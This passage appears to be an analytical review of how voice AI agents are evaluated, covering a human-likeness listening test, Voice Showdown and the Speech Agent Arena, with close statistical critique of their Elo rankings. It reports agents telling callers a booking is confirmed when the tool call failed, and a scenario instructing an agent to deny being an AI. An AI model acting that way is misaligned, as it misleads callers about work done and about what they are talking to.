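| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
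| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14.0% |
| Spark-TTS, reading a script | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| Nari-TTS, reading a script | 37.8% | not tested |
| Real people | 86.7% | 70.0% |

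No agent came near the 50% pass mark. The ranking of the agents is much less certain, because each had only about 60 judgments per language, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

The 50% pass mark is also fairly lenient. In a Turing test where the judge has to pick the human from a pair, 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Here listeners judged one speaker at a time and took real people for human 70% to 87% of the time, so an agent at 50% would still be taken for human less often than real people were.

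These results are for voice agents from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced many of the models. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, Google to Gemini 4, Anthropic to Claude Fable 5.2, Moonshot to Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba to Qwen4-Max. Among dedicated speech models, OpenAI has followed GPT-4o Realtime with GPT Realtime 1.5. Newer agents may do much better. But players who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, so a given voice may become less likely to pass as human as people get used to hearing machines.

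The scripted TTS dialogues fooled listeners more often than most of the agents did. Li and colleagues infer that the agents not only have poor voices but also behave unlike people in conversation. That is plausible, but the TTS dialogues had other advantages. Many of their scripts came from real conversations, and the researchers cloned the voices of ordinary speakers and added background noise.

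### Eighteen ways to sound like a machine

To find out which qualities revealed that the agents were machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students in AI rate the second speaker on 18 dimensions, whereas Meta's form had seven items. A rating of 1 meant strongly machine-like and 5 strongly human-like. Raters used 3 when they were unsure or the dialogue didn't show the quality.

| Group | Dimensions |
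|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic, correct pronunciation, mixing languages, vagueness, fillers, metaphor and implied meaning |
| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, sounds such as laughs and sighs |
| Traces of a body | Breath and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | Flattery, written-style language |
| Emotion | Feeling in the words, feeling in the voice |

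The agents came close to people on memory, logic and correct pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress, rarely said "um" or breathed audibly, and showed little convincing emotion. They also thanked, apologised and agreed too much. An agent told of a plan to spend five days in Korea, for example, might call it "absolutely amazing". Li and colleagues conclude that the agents failed on delivery, emotion and persona rather than understanding. Their conclusion applies only to small talk lasting under a minute, which gives an agent few chances to misunderstand.

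A more serious problem is that the three experts who reviewed the ratings knew which speakers were machines. They revised 29.4% of the ratings, typically by about two points on the five-point scale. They may have corrected careless ratings, but they may also have moved ratings towards what they expected of a machine. Li and colleagues point out that a program told people from machines more accurately when trained on the revised ratings (96.1%, up from 87.9%). That would happen in either case, because ratings that partly encode the right answer make it easier to find. Ratings by experts who didn't know which speakers were machines would have been better evidence.

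The trained program is much better at telling humans from machines than listeners, who were right about 73% of the time. This makes it less useful for predicting what callers will think. On the scripted TTS dialogues, the program was right 93% of the time and people 64%, so it often recognized a machine that sounded human to them.

Nine ordinary AI models were poor detectors, averaging 45% accuracy. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%, because two-thirds of the dialogues contained a machine. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview mostly answered "human" and correctly identified only one of the 144 scripted TTS dialogues.

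### Passing as human when the agent says it's an AI

An agent that opens a call with "Hello, I'm the clinic's AI assistant" fails this test in its first sentence, and Li and colleagues would have excluded the recording. The pass rate measures how well an agent passes as human, which this kind of agent should never try to do.

The test is still useful for finding faults. Flat intonation, stress on the wrong word and constant apologies annoy even a caller who knows she is talking to a machine.

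However, several habits that count as machine-like are useful on the telephone. The rating guide lists very clear pronunciation and precise, definite answers as signs of a machine, and slurred speech and words like "probably" as signs of a person. A developer who trained a receptionist agent to do well on all 18 dimensions could end up with one that slurs its words and sounds unsure of appointment times. Girard and colleagues also found that the most human-sounding agent is not necessarily the one people want to talk to, which is another reason not to make passing as human the goal.

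Sounding human also carries a risk. Callers miss opening sentences, especially when they are put through halfway through a greeting, and the more human the agent sounds, the less likely they are to realize that it is a machine.

Passing as human may be a reasonable goal for a game character, because nobody is misled about what they are hearing. For a disclosed agent, testers could keep most of the 18 dimensions but change the ends of the scale from "machine-like" and "human-like" to "wrong for this call" and "right for this call". An "um" would then score well if it filled the pause while the agent checked the diary, and badly if it served no purpose. The agent would introduce itself as an AI at the start of every recording, so that raters judged it under the same conditions as callers.

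## Voice Showdown and votes cast inside people's own conversations

Two arenas, Talk Arena and Voice Showdown, have people vote on replies to their own spoken questions, because the person who asked knows whether the answer helped. Someone listening to another person's conversation has to guess what the speaker wanted. Talk Arena users read the replies, while Voice Showdown users can also hear them.

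*Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) describes Talk Arena, where 484 paid participants in the United States asked aloud whatever they would expect a voice assistant to handle. For each question, they read replies from two of six unnamed systems and chose the better one or neither. After 7,500 votes, a simple pipeline that turned the speech into text with Whisper and passed it to Llama 3 8B, a small language model, ranked first. It beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took in the audio directly. The mix of questions helps explain this result, since about 77% were of kinds where speaking was mainly a faster way to type. GPT-4o was also the only system built to speak its answers, but participants saw them only as text.

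Li and colleagues then checked whether 20 existing benchmarks, which are fixed tests with known answers, could have predicted the votes. No single benchmark predicted them well, and a combination explained only 30% of the variation in preference. The strongest predictor was a test of guessing the speaker's age. Every system did worse than chance on that test, so some of the 30% may be luck. In a follow-up, *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had people hold ten-minute live conversations with seven models. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with users' satisfaction, but with only seven models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.98.

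### One vote

Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, launched Voice Showdown in March 2026. It runs inside ChatLab, an app where people can talk to many companies' models for free. The median prompt lasts eleven seconds. In that time, a user who has been chatting with Grok Voice about dinner could explain that she has two aubergines, half a tin of tomatoes and no oven.

The app asks for a comparison on fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, and never on prompts under five seconds or filler such as "okay" and "thanks". This time it sends her prompt to Grok Voice and to a hidden rival, say GPT-4o Audio. The software favours pairs of models whose results are still uncertain, so that the most popular models don't take up most of the votes.

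She would recognize Grok by its usual voice, so the app gives it a different one from Grok's catalogue and gives GPT-4o Audio a voice of the same gender. The app waits until both models have begun to produce a reply, then starts loading the two replies together. Reply A always plays first, and a transcript appears beside each reply.

The user has to listen to at least three seconds of each response before choosing A, B, "both good" or "both bad". If the user picks A or B, the app asks what was wrong with the other response. The user can tick one or more of "Model misheard what I said", "Model response was insufficient" and "Model sounded worse", and add a comment. The ranking uses only the vote.

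According to VentureBeat, the app then switches her to the model she voted for. This gives her a reason to vote honestly, since a careless vote could leave her talking to the model she liked less. The older text version, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), only suggests switching.

Matching the start times makes the comparison fairer by preventing differences in delay from influencing votes. In the text version, users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. But matching also makes the comparison less realistic, because silence annoys callers on the telephone, while Voice Showdown doesn't penalize an agent that always pauses for three seconds.

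### Many voices, one score

The first results, from March 18, 2026, cover six models that reply in speech. Each model gets one score for all its voices, so a vote for any of Grok's voices counts as a vote for Grok. Pooling the votes makes this score more precise than separate scores for each voice would be, but it describes an average of the voices.

Gosai and colleagues report that one unnamed model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. If the two voices won 65% and 35% of their votes against the same opponents, they would be about 215 Elo points apart, compared with 140 points between the first and last of the six models. Luck probably exaggerates the gap between the best and worst of many voices, but Girard and colleagues also found large differences within a system.

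To remove other influences, Gosai and colleagues add control terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With one such term it becomes

chance that a user picks the first reply = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c·x))

Here a and b are the strengths of the first and second models, x measures some other difference between their replies, such as how much longer the first one is, and c is the weight of that difference. The computer estimates a, b and c together from the votes. If users tend to choose longer replies whichever model gives them, c will be positive, and a model that wins with longer replies will get less credit for those wins.

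For playing order, x is always 1 because the first reply always plays first. The weight was 0.05, so the first of two equally good replies wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.05), or 51.2% of the time. This is a small advantage, equivalent to about nine Elo points. Broukhim and colleagues found the opposite, an advantage for the second reply.

Another term records which reply came from the model the user was already talking to. Its weight was close to zero, which Gosai and colleagues take as evidence that changing the voice disguises the model. But the weight was also close to zero (0.01) in Dictate, the version of the arena where people speak and read text replies, so there is no voice to disguise. Users may have little loyalty to their current model, or their preference for its familiar way of answering may cancel out their annoyance at losing its usual voice. Testing the disguise properly would require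 leaving the usual voice unchanged in some comparisons.

### Adjusting for length

A second version of the published ranking also controls for reply length and for formatting such as bullet points and bold text.

| Model | Basic score | Adjusted for length and formatting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1,060 | 1,075 | +15 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,059 | 1,102 | +43 |
| Grok Voice | 1,024 | 1,093 | +69 |
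| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1,015 | +53 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 | +53 |

After the adjustment, Gemini falls from a tie for first place to third, and GPT Realtime overtakes Qwen. Because Qwen's score is fixed at 1,000 by definition, the other five models seem to improve. Relative to the average change of 39 points, Grok gains 30 points, Gemini loses 24 and Qwen loses 39. Gosai and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reply length, and Gemini and Qwen give the longest replies. GPT-4o Audio's adjusted lead over Grok is nine points, well within the margin of error.

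The adjusted score estimates which model users would prefer if both replies were equally long. It helps developers who plan to tell the agent how long its answers should be. The basic score is more useful to developers who will use the model unchanged, because it reflects the replies people actually got. Users can also have good reason to prefer a longer reply. If a recipe needs six steps and one model gives only four, the longer reply is better because it includes the missing steps, but the adjustment takes away some of the credit it deserves.

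Voice Showdown probably overstates how much a telephone agent gains from long replies. A caller has to listen to every sentence, whereas a Voice Showdown user can hear three seconds, see that the transcript is long and detailed, and vote for that reply. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners had to play every reply in full, and they favoured longer replies less strongly than readers did.

### Misheard, unhelpful or unpleasant to hear

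Users' reasons for rejecting the losing model show that low scores can have different causes. Qwen lost mainly because of how it sounded, while Grok's failures were spread evenly across the three reasons. Mishearing accounted for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. For example, when one user mentioned an interview with a company called Quest Management, the model misheard the name and gave information about risk management.

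The reasons for failure also change over a conversation. In votes on the first turn, mishearing was the main problem, and poor content made up 23% of failures. From the eleventh turn onwards, poor content was the most common reason, at 43%. Most models also won less often as conversations went on, though the two GPT Realtime models did slightly better.

One explanation is that later questions are harder to answer because they depend on more of the preceding conversation. Another is that the people who reach the eleventh turn differ from those who stop earlier. Someone whose speech the model recognizes poorly, because of an accent or a cheap microphone, will probably give up early, so the later turns come mostly from people whose speech it recognizes well. To separate the two explanations, Gosai and colleagues could compare early and late votes from the same long conversations.

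Prompt length has a similar effect. Mishearing was the leading reason for prompts under 10 seconds, at 38%, and poor content was the leading reason for those over 40 seconds, at 31%. Short recordings give a model fewer clues about the person's words or even their language, while long ones tend to contain harder requests. The percentages can't be a complete three-way split, because three shares of at most 31% would total no more than 93%. Some users must have ticked several reasons or none, and the published figures don't show how Gosai and colleagues counted them.

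Users can also be wrong about why an agent failed. If it answers the wrong question, they may reasonably tick "misheard" even if it heard every word but misunderstood the request. Since users give their reasons after voting, a halo effect is possible here too.

The single score therefore depends on the mix of prompts. For example, one hypothetical model might recognize speech well but give thin answers, while another gives good answers but often misrecognizes speech. If users prefer the first 65% of the time on short prompts and 35% of the time on long ones, it wins 57.5% of the votes when three-quarters of the prompts are short, a lead of about 53 Elo points. When three-quarters are long, the same model trails by about 53 points.

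Voice Showdown excludes prompts under five seconds, presumably because many of them leave little to compare. But mishearing is likely to be most common on these prompts, and calls to a clinic are full of very short turns such as "Tuesday", "the ninth" and "no, the other one". A receptionist agent that often confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" could therefore do quite well in this arena. The arena's conversations also differ from clinic calls in content, since 40% of the prompts are chitchat and another 33% are open questions. Few involve a task that the agent could complete or fail.

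### A transcript, three seconds and a particular group of voters

The transcript makes it hard to know how much of a vote is about speech. Formatting provides some evidence, because listeners can't hear bold text. Richer formatting had a weight of 0.31 in Dictate and 0.07 in the spoken version. Gosai and colleagues attribute the remaining positive weight to users consulting the transcript, but replies with a lot of formatting may also be better organized, which could account for part of the 0.07.

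Text can affect opinions of speech in less obvious ways. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content of a talk. The speakers were human, but a wrong word in an agent's transcript might have the same effect, even if the agent pronounced it correctly. A good transcript could raise ratings by helping users follow a voice they would have struggled to understand on the telephone. An arena could hide the text for a random half of its votes and see whether the ranking changes.

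Three seconds is only enough for seven or eight words at an ordinary speaking rate. In that time, users can tell that a voice is unpleasant or that the reply is in the wrong language, but not whether a recipe needs an oven if the oven first comes up in the fourth sentence. Many users may listen for much longer, but Gosai and colleagues don't report listening times. If most people stop after a few seconds, they are judging a short sample of the voice and a written answer. Publishing a separate ranking from users who heard both replies in full would help, though those users may be more patient than the rest.

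The voters are also unusual. At launch, ChatLab was open to Scale AI's own contributors, more than 500,000 people who label data and judge AI output. About 300,000 of them had tried the app. They may be more careful than ordinary callers, and are probably either more forgiving of AI systems or more alert to their faults. Voting was unpaid when the text version launched, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI lets contributors skip any comparison or opt out altogether.

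The text version's users had a median age of 31, and 88.6% had at least started college. Only 7.4% were 55 or older. The voice users may differ somewhat, but a clinic with many elderly patients can't assume its patients would vote the same way. People who cast fewer than 20 votes each accounted for 95.3% of the text version's votes, so no small group of enthusiasts controlled its ranking. The voice version also covers more than 60 languages, and over a third of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Paid panels rarely cover that many languages or use prompts that people wanted answered for their own purposes.

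### Three losses in four

GPT Realtime 1.5 is OpenAI's successor to GPT Realtime, yet it scored 42 points lower. Gosai and colleagues write that it "loses roughly three out of four head-to-head battles compared to its predecessor". Their scores imply something much milder. With 920 points against 962, its chance of winning a direct comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(42/400)) = 1 / 2.27, or about 44%

It would have to be 191 points behind to lose three times in four. The margin of error doesn't explain the difference, because even the widest gap the two confidence intervals allow, 61 points, gives it a 41% chance of winning. Reply length doesn't explain it either, since the scores adjusted for length are also 42 points apart.

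The sentence most naturally means that GPT Realtime 1.5 lost about 75% of its direct comparisons with GPT Realtime. It could also mean that the new model lost 75% of all its comparisons and the old one lost fewer, but that doesn't match the scores either. Based on the scores, GPT Realtime 1.5 should lose about 64% of the time if it was compared with the other five models equally often, and only 69% of the time even against the top model.

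Ties could explain part of the gap if the "three out of four" figure excludes them. The ranking counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the result towards 50%. GPT Realtime 1.5 could lose 75% of the comparisons that have a winner and still score 44% overall if about three-quarters of all comparisons were ties.

That is more plausible than it sounds for two closely related models. On prompts in other languages, GPT Realtime 1.5 replied in English about 20% of the time and GPT Realtime about 10%. If these mistakes are independent, only GPT Realtime 1.5 makes one in 18% of comparisons, and only GPT Realtime does in 8%. If users call a tie in the other 74%, GPT Realtime 1.5 loses 69% of the comparisons that have a winner but scores 45% when ties count as half. Both numbers are close to the published ones. However, real users would surely find other reasons to choose between two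 replies, so 74% is probably far too many ties.

Chance is another possible explanation, because Gosai and colleagues don't say how many times the two models were compared directly. If the new model's true win rate is 44%, it would win five or fewer of 20 comparisons about 7% of the time, but 25 or fewer of 100 only about 0.01% of the time. The two figures may also come from different days, since the ranking updates daily. The same article gives the effect of the length and formatting adjustment on GPT Realtime's Dictate score as 55 points in the text and 51 in the table. A few days of new votes could easily move a score by four points, but they are very unlikely to move it by 150.

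The last explanation is that a single score per model can't describe how these two compare. The new model may do badly against its predecessor but relatively well against other models, in which case the best-fitting gap between their scores will be a compromise between those results. This could happen because the two models resemble each other, so when their answers are about equally good, the difference in how accurately they hear users decides most votes. Against Qwen, whose voice users often disliked, GPT Realtime 1.5 can mishear a word and still win.

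Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found that giving each model a single score does not fit real votes exactly but still predicts them well. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare typed replies, they rejected the Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.001). They then predicted each new vote from the models' Elo scores and, separately, from earlier votes on the same pair. The average prediction errors were almost identical, at 0.6607 and 0.6619 respectively, compared with 0.693 for a coin toss. A pair's own record can capture patterns between two models that the scores miss, but it contains fewer votes and more noise. Even when predictions are good on average, the error for one pair can be large.

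Scale AI could settle the question by publishing the wins, losses and ties for all 15 pairs. For a choice between two particular models, their direct results are the better guide if there are at least a few hundred, and otherwise the scores are. These models are already old, as OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-2 that May in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). The order of the older two isn't settled either, since GPT Realtime 1.5 is 56 points ahead of GPT Realtime on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks agents by votes on live calls.

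## Speech Agent Arena and the choice between two live calls

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the Speech Agent Arena in August 2026. Participants hold two complete live calls and choose between them, so they experience each agent's delays and interruptions. Voice Showdown users instead judge one reply at a time, after the app has evened out the models' delays. Artificial Analysis also checks whether each agent did what the caller asked, and the most popular agents often didn't.

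### One patient and two receptionists

In the only public scenario, a card tells the participant to play Joanne Mitchell, a new patient who wants a dental check-up. She has to give her member number and ask for Tuesday at 9:30. If that slot is taken, she should ask for the earliest free morning, then have the receptionist read the booking back.

The agent gets its own instructions to play Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental, who must confirm a new patient's registration before booking and must not double-book. It also gets tools, software functions it can call during the conversation to look up the account, check the diary or book a slot. It must call the relevant tool before stating any fact the tool could provide. In demonstration calls by four agents, the booking took between 2 minutes 12 seconds and 3 minutes 10 seconds.

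The participant then makes the same booking with a second hidden agent and chooses the conversation she preferred. She can't declare a tie. She also answers diagnostic questions about the two calls and reports any problems with listening or language, but the ranking uses only her overall choice.

Alex is instructed to stay in character even if the caller asks whether it is an AI. Participants know they are comparing AI models, so this hardly deceives them, but their votes can't measure how patients would react to a receptionist that introduces itself as an AI.

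### Thirty-five errands

The dental booking is one of 15 scenarios in which the agent has to use tools. In another, the caller orders two different pizzas and a side for less than $45 including delivery. The other 20 scenarios need no tools, because the agent's instructions contain the answers. A caller might ask about Sunday opening hours at a swimming pool, or what to bring to a beginners' yoga class. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) explains that the 34 scenarios besides the dental booking are private to reduce overfitting, where developers tune a model to a test and it does better on the test than in real use.

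The callers are paid, screened participants. Fixed errands make the agents easier to compare than the personal questions in Voice Showdown do, since no agent gets an easier set of topics. But the callers don't need what they ask for. For example, the woman playing Joanne Mitchell doesn't have toothache, and she loses nothing if the clinic has no record of her on the day of the appointment.

Most of the agents are speech-to-speech models, but the arena also includes cascaded systems. Artificial Analysis tests these with the supplier's standard parts or in a configuration the supplier requests. At launch, ElevenLabs Agents came fifth of 21 entries, ahead of most speech-to-speech models, while Deepgram's system came twelfth and Inworld's nineteenth.

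Sources disagree on which language model ElevenLabs was using. The launch article lists GPT-4o Mini, the same as Deepgram, but a table on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same as Inworld. Either way, ElevenLabs did much better than a system with the same language model, completing 90.5% of its tasks compared with 73.7% for Deepgram and 69.9% for Inworld. The language model alone therefore doesn't determine how well a cascade does. Speech recognition, the voice and the software that connects the parts to the booking tools could all have contributed to the difference.

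### Which gaps the votes can separate

The arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes Elo scores, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000. The table shows some launch results from August 2026. "Minimal" and "High" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Agent | Elo score | 95% interval | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Minimal | 1,046 | ±30 | 74.6% |
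| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, High | 1,014 | ±29 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | fixed | 85.1% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | ±27 | 89.4% |
| ElevenLabs Agents | 937 | ±28 | 90.5% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, High | 908 | ±28 | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 797 | ±27 | 29.1% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | ±40 | 77.8% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 has no interval because its score is 1,000 by definition, so the other intervals should describe each agent's distance from it. Gemini Minimal's lead of 46 points is larger than its margin of 30, so it is fairly secure. But with a lead of that size, only about 57% of participants would choose Gemini Minimal over GPT-Realtime-1.5. Gemini High's lead of 14 points could easily be due to chance.

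A cautious way to compare two agents that both have intervals is to combine their margins as if they were independent. Two margins of 28 give a margin of √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, on the difference between the scores. By that standard, the votes don't show which Gemini setting is better. Ten agents have scores between 881 and 944, and only 8 of the 45 pairs among them are more than 40 points apart.

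The leaderboard's column of possible ranks makes the ranking look more certain than this. It lists first place as the only possible rank for Gemini Minimal, although the two Gemini agents' intervals overlap. The published ranks fit a rule that compares each agent's interval with the other agents' central scores, as if those scores were exact.

Some of the intervals also look too narrow. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has a margin of 40 points from 186 votes. Even against equally good opponents whose strengths were known exactly, 186 independent votes would leave a margin of about 50 points. Artificial Analysis calls its intervals approximate, and the calculation may include assumptions beyond the votes.

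To appear in the overall ranking, an agent needs at least 100 appearances and an interval of no more than 75 points either way. These conditions are nearly equivalent, since 100 votes against equally good and well-measured opponents give a margin of about 69 points. An agent that loses three-quarters of its comparisons needs about 110 votes to reach 75. A 75-point margin is enough to tell a bad agent from a good one but leaves an agent's rank very uncertain. An agent published at 900 with that margin could belong anywhere from 825 to 975, a range that contained 12 of the 21 agents at launch.

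Artificial Analysis also converts the Elo score into an Arena Score, the percentage of votes the agent would be expected to win against an agent with 800 points:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

For Gemini Minimal, the exponent is (800 − 1,046) / 400, or −0.615. Ten to that power is about 0.243, so the Arena Score is 100 / 1.243, or 80.5. GPT-Realtime-1.5 gets 76.0. The Arena Score and task success each make up a quarter of an overall index for speech-to-speech models. Gemini Minimal's 46-point Elo lead over GPT-Realtime-1.5 therefore accounts for only about 1.1 points on the index, while the gap in task success between Gemini Minimal and Grok accounts for 5.

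### A pleasant call and no booking

Two AI judges assess task success without using the participants' votes. The first reads the scenario and the transcript, and decides whether the participant gave the agent a fair chance. If Joanne forgets to ask the agent to read back the booking, the call still counts, because that doesn't change which slot the agent should book. But if she asks for an afternoon, the judge excludes the call, because her card says she can only do mornings.

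The second judge compares the transcript with a log of the agent's tool calls. The agent succeeds only if it made the right booking with the right details and took no final action that the caller hadn't asked for. A wrong date is a failure, even if the agent read it back politely. The judge allows a failed attempt followed by a correct one, and a plausible misspelling of a name the caller never spelled out.

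A call counts as successful if the agent meets the participant's final request, even if that request differs from her card in some harmless way. However, the judges read transcripts rather than hear the calls, so a transcription error could hide a failure or make a success look like one. Excluding calls could also help bad agents a little. If a participant gives up in frustration before she has asked for a slot, the first judge may blame her, and the agent's worst call is then excluded.

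At launch, Gemini Minimal was the most preferred agent but completed only 74.6% of its tasks (interval 69.4% to 79.2%), while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High completed 94.7% (interval 91.5% to 96.8%). Yet their Elo scores imply that 69% of participants would choose Gemini over Grok.

Artificial Analysis notes that a conversation can sound as though the agent completed the request when the final tool call failed. A caller who hears "You're all set for Wednesday at quarter past ten" can't tell whether the booking went into the diary. Asking the agent to read the booking back doesn't help, because it can repeat the time without having booked anything. The participant votes straight after the calls, whereas a real patient would discover the mistake when she arrived at the clinic. An agent that skips the booking step may even seem better, because the caller waits less.

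The launch comparison probably overstates the conflict somewhat. The score of 1,046 covers all 35 scenarios, 20 of which had no task to fail. Artificial Analysis also calculates separate Elo scores for the 15 tool-based scenarios, which would be fairer to compare with task success. The success rate, in turn, doesn't cover the other 20 scenarios, so quoting the wrong price for the swimming pool doesn't lower an agent's rate.

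Across all 21 agents, the rank correlation between preference and task success was about 0.29, low enough that it could be due to chance. A more direct test would count how often participants chose the successful agent in rounds where exactly one of the two completed the task. A result near 50% would mean that participants either don't notice failures or don't much mind them. The arena already collects the votes and tool logs needed for this test.

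### Standings in early December 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives newer scores for 25 speech-to-speech models. It does not report intervals or include cascaded systems. The table shows the top eight models and two others, and its last column gives the average time before a model starts to speak.

| Model | Elo score | Tasks completed | Seconds to first audio |
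|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Minimal | 1,078 | 74.1% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, High | 1,063 | 73.1% | 2.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1,063 | 94.6% | 1.18 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1,062 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| Phonic 1.1, High | 1,051 | 93.0% | 0.80 |
| Phonic 1, High | 1,014 | 93.8% | 0.61 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 1,001 | 90.2% | 1.24 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 87.9% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 4 Live, High | 949 | 90.8% | 0.39 |
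| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 816 | 29.5% | 0.79 |

The top five agents are within 27 points of each other, too close to rank if their margins of error are like those at launch. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 are nearly as popular as the leader and complete about 95% of their tasks, so a clinic no longer has to choose between an agent that callers like and one that makes the booking. Newer models aren't always more popular. Gemini 4 Live completes far more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal, but based on its score, only about 32% of participants would choose it over the older model.

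Fourteen models other than GPT-Realtime-1.5 appear in both the August and December tables, and all 14 scores rose, typically by about 50 points. Since they can't all have improved against each other, the simplest explanation is that GPT-Realtime-1.5 did worse in later votes. Its score is fixed at 1,000, so its losses raise the other models' scores. Comparing gaps between models is therefore safer than following one model's score over time. For example, GPT Realtime was 56 points behind GPT-Realtime-1.5 at launch and is now 32 behind, so the order of those two is less certain than it seemed in August.

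Early scores can also change a lot as votes come in. *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), the October announcement by Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, lists arena scores of 1,070 for Grok Voice 3.0 and 1,048 for one version of GPT-Live-1. By December, the two scores were 1,062 and 984, so the gap had grown from 22 points to 78.

This matters for the overall index because its rules freeze a model's Elo score when the model first qualifies for publication. GPT-Live-1 would have an Arena Score of 80.7 if its October Elo score was frozen, compared with 74.3 using its December score. A model can therefore keep a higher score that resulted from luck in its first hundred or so votes.

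### Response speed and preference

At launch, Artificial Analysis reported that raters generally preferred agents that responded faster, and suggested that quick replies contribute to a better conversation. Gemini Minimal, the leader, took 0.96 seconds to start speaking. GPT-Realtime-2 High took 1.14 seconds and scored 914, while Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus took 1.54 seconds and came last with 699.

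The December figures show only a weak link between speed and preference, though it would be surprising if speed made no difference. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.2, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The fastest model, Gemini 4 Live, ranks sixteenth for preference, and the slowest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High, is tied for second.

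Artificial Analysis measures response times on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions, some of which ask the model to count the fruit in a long list or work out who is lying. These times may differ from the delays in the calls. A model may think for three seconds about a logic puzzle but answer "Are you open on Sunday?" immediately. Even a model that responds quickly to puzzles may leave a long silence while it checks the clinic's diary, which the puzzles don't require.

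Even measuring delays during the calls wouldn't show whether faster responses win votes, because fast agents may also be better in other ways. In the conversations that Artificial Analysis reviewed, the preferred agents tended to respond quickly, but they also sounded more natural and produced fewer odd noises.

Comparing two settings of the same model removes some of the differences between suppliers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes about two seconds longer on the puzzles at its High setting than at Minimal, but scores only 15 Elo points lower. GPT-Realtime-2.1 takes about a quarter of a second longer at High and scores 2 points lower. These small gaps suggest that the puzzle delay has little influence on votes, though extra reasoning may also improve the answers and offset the longer wait.

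An experiment could test whether speed affects participants' choices by pairing an agent with itself and adding a second of silence before every reply in one of the two calls, chosen at random. The agent's voice, instructions and abilities would be the same in both calls, so if participants chose the faster one clearly more than half the time, speed would be the cause. With 400 rounds, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

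### One rater per call

Unlike recordings, live calls test how an agent copes when the caller interrupts, changes her mind or says "the other one". The agent's mistakes also affect what she says next, and she experiences the consequences, such as having to repeat her member number three times.

The drawback of live calls is that no two are the same, since even the same agent may answer differently the second time. Measures of agreement between raters, such as Krippendorff's alpha, need at least two people to judge the same sample. In Speech Agent Arena, each pair of calls has one participant and one vote, so these measures cannot assess agreement on any pair, however many rounds the arena collects.

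There are also few near-repeats. The launch leaderboard represents about 7,200 rounds. Its 21 agents form 210 pairs, so each pair has about 34 rounds on average, or roughly one per scenario. Grouping similar rounds would therefore not avoid the problem.

We can use the Elo scores to predict how often two participants would choose the same agent. Gemini Minimal is expected to win 57% of its comparisons with GPT-Realtime-1.5, so two random participants would agree about 51% of the time. This estimate is based on the agents' average popularity, so it doesn't show whether people disagree because they have different tastes or because one of them happened to get a bad call.

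Repeat calls would help with part of this. The same participant could compare the same two agents again a week later, in the opposite order. But if she changed her mind, the reason could be her own inconsistency, the new order or a change in how the agents behaved.

Outside listeners could help explain why a participant's choice changed between rounds. Suppose nine people listen to recordings of both rounds. If most of them prefer agent A each time but the participant switches from A to B, her judgment or the order is the likely reason. If the listeners switch too, the agents probably behaved differently. The votes would also measure agreement among people listening to those recordings, though not among the people who held the calls. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish participants' recordings or transcripts, so other researchers can't run this test themselves.

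Call order is a simpler problem, but it is unclear from the published method whether the arena randomizes it. By the second call, the participant may already expect to hear that Tuesday at 9:30 is taken, which could make the second agent seem quicker and more competent. A random order would balance this effect across agents, but if new agents usually come second, their scores could be too high or too low.

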